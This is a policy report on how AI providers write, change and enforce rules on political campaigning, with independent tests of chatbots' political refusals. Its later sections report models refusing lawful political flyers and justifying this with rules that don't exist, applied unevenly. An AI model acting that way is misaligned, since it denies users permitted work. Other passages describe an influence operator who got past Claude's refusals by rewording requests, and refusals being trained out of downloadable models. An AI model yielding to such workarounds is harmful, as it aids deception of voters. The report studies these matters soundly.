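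This evidence supports rules against hiding who is speaking, and it suggests that providers need to investigate accounts as well as refuse requests. One Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same method to promote shops. A single request like this can look like ordinary marketing. In Malaysia, another operator combined about a thousand fake accounts with millions of voter records. Claude refused several of this operator's requests, but the operator reworded them and carried on. A broader ban on campaigning would add little, because these operators were already breaking the rules and concealing it.

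### Fabricated media of candidates

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. These figures cover more than deepfakes. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), an earlier count from September, included any ad that AI had generated or enhanced. It also missed some ads because the researchers relied on news reports, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring.

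Some of the ads did show events that never happened. PolitiFact examined a series mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, in which a lifelike Talarico says "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes another ad showing the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card reading "Celebrate 9/11".

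Talarico won, although Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. Republicans, whose allies bought most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses. This is weak evidence about the ads' effects, because Republicans may have lost for other reasons and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. But it does rule out the more extreme prediction that realistic fakes would outweigh everything else voters knew about a candidate.

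AI-generated political content may also do damage that an election result can't measure. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) pointed to deeper divisions and a loss of trust. Candidates also have grounds to complain about a fabricated confession whether or not it loses them any votes. That is enough to justify a rule like OpenAI's on using a person's likeness without consent, with room for obvious satire. Preventing this harm doesn't require a ban on all campaign material.

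Providers also have a practical reason to act when someone makes the image instead of leaving voters to detect it. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the same chatbot had made them.

### False voting information

In January 2024 a robocall using an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. It's hard to know whether the call kept anyone from voting, and there is less evidence on the size of this harm than on persuasion. But a ban on misleading people about voting is easier to defend than a ban on persuasion, because anyone can check a polling date against the official calendar, no honest campaign needs to publish a false one, and people who miss the election because of a false date can't vote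 after the polls close.

A wrong date does the same damage whether the error is careless or deliberate. This is a reason for a model to correct the date in the council candidate's email in either case, although suspending the candidate's account would make sense only if the error was deliberate. Chatbots' own wrong answers about voting are a related problem, but a rule for users can't solve it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met just before the midterms wanted better coordination between election officials, AI companies and civil society, and more resources for the officials.

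### Are the fears overstated?

Predictions about AI and elections have a poor record so far. The 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The Wesleyan researchers later estimated that spending on AI ads in that election cycle was about $50,000, Xinhua reports. AI ads appeared in large numbers in 2026 but had no obvious effect on the results.

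Sceptics can reasonably add that the participants in the persuasion experiments were paid, so the experiments don't test the hardest part of campaigning, which is getting voters' attention. A voter who gets a message from the council candidate can delete it immediately.

However, the midterms were mainly a test of AI-made ads. They provide much less evidence about chatbots that argue with voters one at a time. That format has the largest measured effects, and OpenAI forbids campaigns to build it. A one-point shift could also decide a close race but would be hard to see in the results. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about fake videos than about chatbots.

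Broad bans also do harm, and the best direct evidence is Anthropic's own history. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a ban on all political campaigning and lobbying during that year's election. In August 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ban after users said it had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic didn't say how many users had complained or how much of their work the ban had prevented.

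Civic groups could also benefit from the same tools. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a voter guide built from prompts, without a specially trained model or a dedicated application. Such a guide can adjust to what a voter already knows and work in dozens of languages, but its answers can also be confidently false or biased toward one side. OpenAI's ban on public-facing campaign chatbots might cover a guide like this if a party offered it to its primary voters, even if it treated every candidate fairly.

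Small campaigns and challengers probably lose the most from a broad ban. A senator's campaign can pay staff to write 5,000 emails, while a council candidate may have to write them alone in the evenings with ChatGPT. This argument rests on how campaigns work, because direct measurements of the harm are lacking. But lifting a ban wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, since rich campaigns can use AI too and can buy the attention that small ones struggle to get.

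Rich campaigns can also more easily avoid a provider's rules. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues added a second model to a small, freely downloadable Llama model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with engineers could run a similar system on its own computers, where OpenAI's ban on campaigning doesn't apply.

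## How are the rules written and changed?

Anthropic has published five versions of its usage policy since September 2023. Its political rules became much stricter in 2024 and then looser in two steps. OpenAI's political rule has changed less, but its history is harder to follow.

### Anthropic's political rules from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's usage policy effective September 15, 2023 listed uses that were off limits to businesses, including "creating targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums" and political advocacy or lobbying. Individuals faced no such ban, although nobody could use Claude for disinformation campaigns. A candidate drafting a speech at home was therefore probably within the rules, while a consultancy drafting the same speech for a client was not. The policy ended with an email address where businesses could ask whether their use was permitted.

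Anthropic had been preparing for the 2024 elections since July 2023, according to its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024). The next version of its usage policy, effective June 6, 2024, was far broader. It forbade all users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". The words "issue or position" extended the rule well beyond elections. Read literally, it barred a student from asking Claude for a persuasive essay in favour of nuclear power. A separate clause on lobbying covered direct communication with officials about policy, so the council candidate's letter about bus funding was forbidden too.

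The broad ban remained through another revision on June 26, 2024 and lasted until September 2025. When Anthropic dropped it, the company said it had thought a broad rule appropriate because the risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes were unknown. That is a reason for caution in general, and it applies equally to a single speech and a million emails. By 2025 users had told the company that the ban was hindering their research, teaching and writing. On August 15, Anthropic announced a narrower rule, which took effect 31 days later. It allowed users to argue for a candidate or a cause but still prohibited them from deceiving voters, disrupting elections or targeting voters individually.

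Anthropic next removed the ban on targeting in its current policy, announced on October 8, 2026 and effective November 12. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new text with the old one for the marketing news site PPC Land and found that the new one omits a clause against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data."

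The table applies four of the five versions to three of the council candidate's tasks.

| In force from | Speech draft | 5,000 personalised emails | Lobbying letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2023 | Forbidden for businesses only | Forbidden for businesses only | Forbidden for businesses only |
| June 6, 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| September 15, 2025 | Allowed | Forbidden: voter targeting | Allowed if not deceptive |
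| November 12, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed if they disclose AI | Allowed if the sponsor is open |

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, and the new section on deceptive campaigns fits that description. Anthropic had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section gathers them in one place.

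Dropping the targeting ban did more than clarify the policy, because the candidate's emails were forbidden on November 11 and allowed a day later. Anthropic listed the change under the heading "Refocusing our elections section". The experiments on personalised wording would support the change, though they don't address the privacy objection. The current rules on tracking and scoring people still cover part of that concern.

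Rijo also noticed that Anthropic has removed automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses. Under the previous policy, anyone who used Claude to generate and publish content automatically had to have a person review it and had to disclose the use of AI. A party that runs an openly partisan news site no longer has to meet those two requirements, though it still can't publish falsehoods or hide who is behind the site.

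Few people seem to have paid much attention to the political changes. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, that the headlines were mostly about a new ban on sustained, needless abuse of the models. The guide's own summary devotes one of its nine rows to elections.

### Announced before the midterms, in force after them

Anthropic announced the new policy 26 days before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and the policy took effect nine days after them. The targeting ban therefore applied throughout the campaign, and campaigns knew in the last weeks that it was about to end.

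The timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic says it updates the policy every year, and 35 days' notice is close to the 31 days it gave in 2025. There is also a good argument for the timing, intended or not, because relaxing a campaign rule in October helps whichever side is quicker to use it. The drawback is that the looser rule was not in force during the one period when journalists, campaigns and researchers were all watching how people used AI in an election.

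Six days after announcing the policy, Anthropic published *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer app, were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

Hardly anyone in these figures came up against the old rules, including the targeting ban, but that doesn't show that the rules did little harm or little good. The figures leave out software built on Claude, which a campaign that wanted to write to thousands of voters would be more likely to use than the consumer app. They also leave out people who read the policy and didn't ask.

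### Different terms for governments

Anthropic's June 2024 policy added a clause that was not in the 2023 version. It allows the company to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that change the restrictions to suit the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately address the potential harms. The current policy repeats the clause word for word.

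The practical case for such contracts is that some public bodies have legal duties that a policy written for everyone fits badly. But the clause doesn't require Anthropic to publish a contract or disclose that one exists, and it isn't confined to particular sections of the policy. The general rules forbid fake personas, for example, but the clause as worded would let Anthropic agree to an exception for a foreign ministry that wants to answer another state's propaganda from accounts under false names. When Anthropic described its exceptions in June 2024, however, it said that they allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis and that its restrictions on disinformation campaigns and censorship still applied.

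A campaign or a civic group has no comparable route. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards in some fields and names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for political work. A researcher who wants Claude to write sample disinformation for a study would have to ask for individual permission. OpenAI can make exceptions for partners it chooses, and this power is wider in one respect because it isn't limited to governments.

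### OpenAI's rule from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI began with a fairly detailed rule. In March 2023 its policy prohibited four kinds of campaigning and lobbying, none of which covered writing a single speech: producing campaign material in high volumes, aiming it at particular demographic groups, building chatbots that gave out campaign information or argued for a side, and building products for campaigns or lobbyists.

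The company rewrote its policies in January 2024 and explained the political rule in a statement about that year's elections. It said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and that it wouldn't let people build applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more.

In October 2025 OpenAI merged its rules for different products into one list and cut the political rule to the single line still in force. The rule now covered all users but no longer explained what campaigning meant. The help-centre article, online by June 2026, restored the explanation. Its examples resemble the 2023 list, again including volume, segmented messages and chatbots, and OpenAI has added more about automation.

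OpenAI has changed its reason for the rule more than the rule itself. It now says its limits give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Its 2024 reason depended on an open question about persuasion, which the persuasion experiments have since made a good start on answering. Under the 2024 reasoning, their results would favour relaxing the rule on personalised emails and keeping the one on chatbots.

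The newer reason is harder to test. OpenAI hasn't explained how anyone would know that society has adapted, and it has set no date for a review, so the same argument could justify the ban in 2028 or 2032. The argument has some merit because election officials and voters need time to get used to new tools, but a campaign that disagrees with the ban has very little to argue against.

The article also doesn't name anyone OpenAI consulted about the definition. It has no effective date, so a campaign can't tell from it how much notice, if any, OpenAI gave of the current wording.

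### What happens to old versions

Anthropic keeps its old policies online, each with its effective date and a notice that a newer version has replaced it. It links the current policy to the previous one, provides a PDF copy, and offers to email people when the policy changes.

The archive lets outsiders check for changes beyond those the company chooses to announce. Rijo found, for example, that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, where it previously had to learn of one, and that warnings have been added to the list of possible responses. The older texts show that the 2023 policy also allowed warnings, but that the option was gone by June 2024.

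OpenAI publishes a changelog for its main policy, but the details of its political rule are in a help-centre article that OpenAI overwrites. When the article showed "Updated: 2 hours ago", readers could not see what had changed. If OpenAI removed the permission to draft speeches, the council candidate would have no official copy of the earlier wording to cite in a dispute. Outside copies, such as the Databricks printout of the main policy from November 2025, exist only by chance.

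Meta, by contrast, publishes a separate policy for each generation of its Llama models. The Llama 4 policy didn't replace the Llama 3 policy, and a developer who still runs the older model can read the rules that came with it.

### Comparison with a public agency

A US federal agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to follow the notice-and-comment process in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal and invites written comments from anyone. After considering them, it publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. People affected by the rule can challenge it in court, and the agency may lose if it ignored a serious objection or can't justify a change in policy.

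Anthropic gives reasonably good notice. Its notice periods of 31 and 35 days are both slightly longer than the agency minimum, and its announcements serve roughly the same function as the statement of purpose. But it lacks the comment stage. The text it announced on October 8 was final, so the 35 days gave customers time to comply but no chance to object.

Outsiders influence the policy. Users' complaints helped end the broad ban in 2025, and Anthropic says it works with policymakers, subject matter experts and civil society to evaluate its rules. But it didn't name them or publish what they said. If a government agency had made the change, anyone could look up who asked for it, whether groups representing voters opposed it, and how the agency answered them. An agency that dropped a ban on voter targeting would also have to address its earlier view that targeting was invasive.

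Customers have an advantage over everyone else in shaping the rules. Anthropic cites customer feedback as one reason for its yearly updates. A campaign consultant who pays for Claude can complain about a ban on personalised messages, but the voters who would receive them mostly don't know the rule exists.

Providers do have the advantage of speed. Notice and comment often takes a year or more, while Anthropic described the fake news networks in September 2026 and had its reorganised section on them in force by mid-November. Speed mattered less than usual in this case because the conduct was already forbidden. Agencies can skip the comment stage when they only interpret an existing rule. OpenAI's help-centre article looks much like such guidance, so it would be unfair to criticise OpenAI just for not consulting the public on it. However, agency guidance doesn't have the force of law, whereas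 OpenAI's terms oblige users to follow whatever documentation the company publishes.

### The outside review of free expression

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with three outside organisations to review how its models handle freedom of expression, including in political conversations. They are The Future of Free Speech, which is based at Vanderbilt University; the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank; and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say in how AI develops.

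The announcement has only one sentence about the review. Anthropic didn't describe the method, set a deadline, or promise to publish the findings or act on them. Neither the company nor the three groups appear to have published any results by early December 2026. By contrast, Anthropic has released the method and data for its own test of political even-handedness, so that others can repeat it.

The review is also about the models' behaviour, which is separate from the rules for users. If the reviewers found that Claude refuses too many requests for political satire, Anthropic could change how it trains the model. That would help a cartoonist whose requests Claude declines, but it wouldn't settle whether the usage policy's ban on humiliating individuals covers their cartoon.

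## How are the rules enforced, and can a user appeal?

If the council candidate ignores OpenAI's ban and starts writing the 5,000 personalised emails in ChatGPT, the consequences could range from a refusal to the loss of the account. OpenAI and Anthropic describe roughly the same sequence of enforcement steps, but neither promises to take them all in order.

### From a flag to a suspension

Enforcement usually begins with a classifier. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several can monitor one conversation while it carries on normally, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and reports from users.

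It isn't clear how well these systems recognise campaigning. In 2023 OpenAI told the news site Semafor that it was working on a classifier to flag large volumes of campaign or lobbying text, as Futurism reported. But the examples of harmful content in OpenAI's description of its 2024 detection methods for EU readers were harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors. Bulk campaigning is harder to spot than any of these because each email looks innocent on its own, and only the number of emails and where they are sent break the rule.

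A classifier may block an answer it flags, or the model may refuse on its own. In 2024 Anthropic also used "prompt modifications" on Claude.ai, which change the instructions the model receives, and a user might not notice them. Even if the candidate sees a block, they can't tell much about whether the account is at risk, because Anthropic doesn't treat a block as proof of a violation.

Human reviewers may then look at flagged material. In 2024, trained staff at OpenAI typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to account closure. An automated system recorded each account's violations and sent warnings that mentioned possible termination.

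Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts break its policy. It warns businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface (API) when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds. A campaign-software firm could therefore get a warning because of a few of its clients. If the thresholds depend on the share of traffic that breaks the policy, the firm might get no warning about a single client who breaks the rules.

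The next penalties are throttling, which slows or restricts access, then suspension and termination. Neither company publishes a scale of penalties. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation, the user's record and any legal requirements, so the candidate can't know in advance whether 5,000 emails would lead to a warning or a ban. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people, and on its face this right doesn't require a breach.

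In serious cases the provider may share information about misuse outside the company. Anthropic shared intelligence about the operations in its September 2026 threat report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The report covers suspected state-sponsored groups, propaganda institutions and criminals, so a provider is unlikely to report a minor violation, such as a council candidate sending too many emails.

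### What an appeal involves

When OpenAI closes an account, it says it "may" email the user details and reasons. The user can appeal through the link in that email or through a web form, and OpenAI asks for account numbers and any relevant context. Its list of common violations includes spam, scams and harassment but not political campaigning, so a candidate whose account is closed might have to guess which rule was at issue. OpenAI also accepts appeals against warnings. In 2024, a human reviewed appeals against termination.

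To appeal a ban, Anthropic users log in and fill out a form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Members of a suspended organisation can request a review, and people who dispute a warning can send an email. Banned users can still export their data, although they may not get all of it, depending on the violation.

Neither company sets a deadline for answering appeals. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible", and Anthropic's appeals page warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Delays matter more in politics than in most fields. A candidate who loses an account ten days before the vote and gets it back three weeks later will have gone without the tool for the last ten days of the campaign. In the EU, users also have statutory rights to be given reasons for a decision and to complain about it.

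Two unverified user complaints suggest how appeals can go wrong, though neither concerns politics. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing an account in July 2026 over unspecified activity and having the appeal rejected without explanation. In *Requesting Help*, a developer on Google's forum describes a suspended Gemini project, an appeal form limited to 500 characters, and no reply after ten days.

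Anthropic is unusual in publishing the results of appeals. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 (about 3%) succeeded. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 (about 4%) succeeded.

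The number of bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient, but the totals don't show which. They also don't show how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Many of the others were probably spammers or people in unsupported countries who had no grounds for appeal, but some may have had a valid case.

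### The Dean Phillips chatbot

The best-documented enforcement of a political rule came just before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary. We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of a candidate), supported the Democratic congressman Dean Phillips against Joe Biden. It hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and imitated Phillips's voice in conversations with voters. NY1 (2024) reported that the bot carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool.

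OpenAI shut down Dean.Bot after a few days. It did so on the Friday before the Tuesday primary, according to GZERO Media, and also suspended Delphi's access. OpenAI told Reuters, in a story carried by Rappler, that the developer was "knowingly violating" its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that OpenAI's terms allowed the bot.

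OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited applications for political campaigning, which supported its position. But if Delphi made an honest mistake, a warning might have been enough. Even a successful appeal would probably have come too late.

OpenAI suspended Delphi because Delphi held the account. The super PAC, which had received $1 million from the investor Bill Ackman according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*, could look for another supplier. Enforcement through an operator generally works this way, which gives software firms a strong reason to turn away political clients with borderline plans.

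The Dean.Bot case is weak evidence that OpenAI can detect campaigning, because the bot had its own public web address and a candidate's name on it. Someone who copies campaign emails out of ChatGPT and sends them from another program is much harder to find.

### Enforcement against campaigns since then

Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators. By comparison, the company banned 1.1 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2024. The election violations it found were mainly political campaigning, nearly all of which it prohibited at the time. Some of those users may have done things that the current policy allows, such as drafting a speech.

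The public cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern covert operations. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister (NTD, *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, 2026). No established outlet appears to have reported a provider suspending an openly run election campaign in those two years. An online article, *Why Anthropic Blocked the Trump Campaign from Using Claude*, alleges that Anthropic warned the Trump campaign and then cut it off, but this is unproven without confirmation from an established outlet.

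The scarcity of cases may mean that campaigns mostly follow the rules, that providers miss violations, or that providers handle violations through refusals and private warnings that never reach the press.

### What tests and violation rates can show

In Anthropic's April 2026 election test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, or one error in 600 requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors. The test is more useful because 300 of the requests were legitimate, so a model that refused every request about elections would score only 50%.

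The model could still fail on up to about 1% of harmful requests despite its perfect score on 300 of them. By a standard rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. At a 1% failure rate, an operator who sent 5,000 harmful requests could expect about 50 successes. This calculation also assumes that the test requests, which Anthropic chose itself, resemble those of real offenders.

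The models did worse when Anthropic simulated influence operations over several turns of conversation, with step-by-step tactics like those a real operator might use. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic adds that the deployed models have further monitoring. Independent researchers test refusals separately, but none of these tests measures whether a provider later finds and suspends the user.

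The violation rate of about 0.002% that Anthropic reported in October 2026 measures how often people ask for forbidden things, not how the rules are enforced. If the rate refers to the whole sample of 250,000 conversations, it amounts to five conversations. With a count that small, sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of about two to twelve.

The sample also came from a single week before the election. Conversations specifically about elections or voting rose from about 0.51% of US use of Claude.ai in that sample to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic says misuse remained rare, but the October misuse rate can't be assumed to hold for November. That rate also includes only the violations that Anthropic's analysis recognised, so it could miss a campaign that split its work into innocent-looking requests.

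False positives (innocent conversations wrongly flagged) are a serious problem when offences are rare. The October rate implies that 20 in every million conversations break the election rules. A classifier that caught 19 of those 20 but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent conversations would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. If the provider suspended every user it flagged, almost all of them would be innocent.

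Screening only the roughly 5,100 conversations about elections would reduce the false alarms to about five at the same error rate. But the error rate would probably go up, because a legitimate campaign speech looks much more like a violation than a recipe does. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 100 of these conversations, it would raise about 51 false alarms for 19 real cases, and everyone it wrongly flagged would have been talking about elections. These error rates are invented, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published real ones for its election classifiers. The risk of false alarms is why human review matters so much before a suspension.

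### What the providers disclose

Anthropic publishes only combined totals for bans and appeals under all its rules, including those on where people may open accounts. It doesn't report election cases separately, so outsiders can't tell how many campaigners it banned in 2026 or how many of them won an appeal.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page has worldwide counts of government data requests and child safety reports, but no worldwide total of bans or appeals. OpenAI says in its election statement that it restricts or terminates access when it finds abuse, but doesn't say how often.

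OpenAI and Anthropic both publish moderation data for the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service and counts two actions on the same content separately, so the suspension figure overstates how many people lost access. Anthropic's EU report covers only some features of Claude.ai. OpenAI will soon have to disclose more, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists twice-yearly moderation reports and independent audits among the duties that take effect four months after designation.

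Brazil's electoral court required platforms with more than 5 million users in the country to file election compliance plans by August 16, 2026, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) is about ChatGPT. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) comes from the social network X, and its file name also mentions xAI's chatbot Grok. These plans describe what each company intends to do, and it is unclear whether the court has the capacity to track how they are carried out.

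Meta's published account of election enforcement is about its social networks, not Llama.

Outside researchers could fill some of these gaps if they had access. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on how people use AI, and that the labs often analyze it to answer their own questions. In spring 2026, the company let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage. A similar study could measure how often Claude blocks legitimate campaign work, which a count of violations doesn't show.

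### Cloud resale and downloadable models

Enforcement weakens when a customer uses a model through a cloud company. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but in 2024 Anthropic audited uses on its own API and relied on cooperation with Amazon and Google to detect election-related harms on their clouds.

Suppose the candidate uses a campaign-software firm that rents Claude through Amazon. Amazon knows the firm, but perhaps only the firm knows that the client is a campaign. Anthropic is one step further from the candidate than Amazon is. To stop the candidate without cutting off the firm's other clients, Anthropic needs help from the firm, which would lose a paying customer.

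When a downloadable model runs on someone else's computer, its developer has no user account to police and can't see the prompts, send a warning or suspend anyone. The refusals the developer trained into the model remain at first, but a user with some technical skill can train them away. After OpenAI suspended Delphi, the super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to the news item *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

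The developer can then enforce its rules only through the licence. To do so, it would have to learn of the breach, identify the user and go to court. Klyman described the enforceability of such terms in 2024 as largely untested. A cloud company that hosts the model may still be able to close an account under its own rules, and a social network may be able to remove posts.

If a rival of the candidate used Llama on a laptop to write texts with a false polling date, Meta would probably find out only if the texts appeared on Facebook or in the news.

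## Do the models' answers follow the written rules?

The largest independent tests of political refusals measure whether models refuse political requests that are lawful and that their providers' policies may well allow. They don't cover the opposite failure, such as agreeing to the council candidate's request for 5,000 emails. Other researchers have checked whether chatbots give voters correct information and whether they take sides.

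### Flyers and poems against governments

The most detailed test of refusals is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that rules on disputed content decisions at Meta, which funds it through a trust. In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and two were for text justifying or satirising violence.

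Each request named a leader, an office, an institution or ruling party, or a government. The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

The researchers prompted the models in English from an Australian internet address. They used cloud services, switched off the services' extra content filters, and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. This setup isolates the refusals that developers train into a model, but it doesn't reproduce what someone sees in the ChatGPT or Gemini app.

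The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The uncertainty is large (the interval runs from about 3 to 27), probably in part because the study covers only ten places. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary on the study, singles out China, for which the refusal rate was 45%.

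A few models account for most of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick went from 0% to 30%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 1% to 30%. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both groups, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none at all. (One of the Board's own tables gives different figures for several models, including some refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, so the results for single models need some caution.)

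Speech laws explain only part of the pattern. Taiwan protects political speech well, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other places with permissive speech laws. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced all five flyers attacking President Erdoğan, even though Turkey punishes critics. I suspect some models treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive, whatever the local law.

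### Rules that don't seem to exist

Some models justified their refusals with rules that the Oversight Board couldn't find and that the models didn't apply evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four of five flyers against Erdoğan. In one refusal it said that it couldn't target world leaders and that this applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write three of five flyers against Xi Jinping, in one case saying that it didn't produce political advocacy, but wrote all five against Trump.

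In other cases the models cited real laws that didn't apply to the user. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand because of Thai lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarchy a crime. Most of the providers tell users to obey local law, so a refusal might have some written basis if the user were in Thailand. But the request came from Australia, where mocking a foreign king is legal.

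A model's account of why it refused is not reliable evidence of the cause, as the Board warns. The Board also says that its study can't identify the cause. Models may have absorbed official attitudes from their training data, developers may have trained them to avoid legal or commercial trouble, or a company may have restricted them deliberately. Some separate evidence supports the first explanation. According to the news report *AI chatbots might spread gov’t curbs on online speech*, scholars at American universities found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign controls when developers train them on non-English text that governments have influenced.

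The Board's definition of refusal also raises the refusal rates somewhat. The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral, and did the same for balanced answers to yes-or-no questions. This is reasonable for flyers, since someone who asks for a protest flyer doesn't want a neutral one, but more debatable for opinions, where many people would prefer a balanced answer.

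The models refused 41% of opinion questions for both groups of countries, but their answers to the rest differed. They were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. Their reasons for advising against protesting restrictive governments were mostly about safety rather than praise for those governments. Of these answers, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of those advising against protesting permissive governments. DeepSeek's models showed clearer favouritism. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion questions about China favourably.

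### Refusals from 2024 to 2025

Models refused many more requests in early 2024. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) tested six chatbots for The Future of Free Speech, one of the groups that Anthropic later asked to review its models. They asked for the main arguments behind controversial claims, such as that transgender women shouldn't compete in women's tournaments, and for Facebook posts for and against those claims. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the requests, and they were often willing to write for one side of a dispute but not the other. The authors called this evidence anecdotal.

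In a larger follow-up, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent 64 prompts to each of eight models between August 26 and September 10, 2025. Twenty-four prompts asked for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts, on subjects such as reparations for slavery, Marine Le Pen's exclusion from the French presidential election, and whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The table shows the share of prompts each model accepted.

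| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | All prompts, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not reported |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not reported |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not reported |
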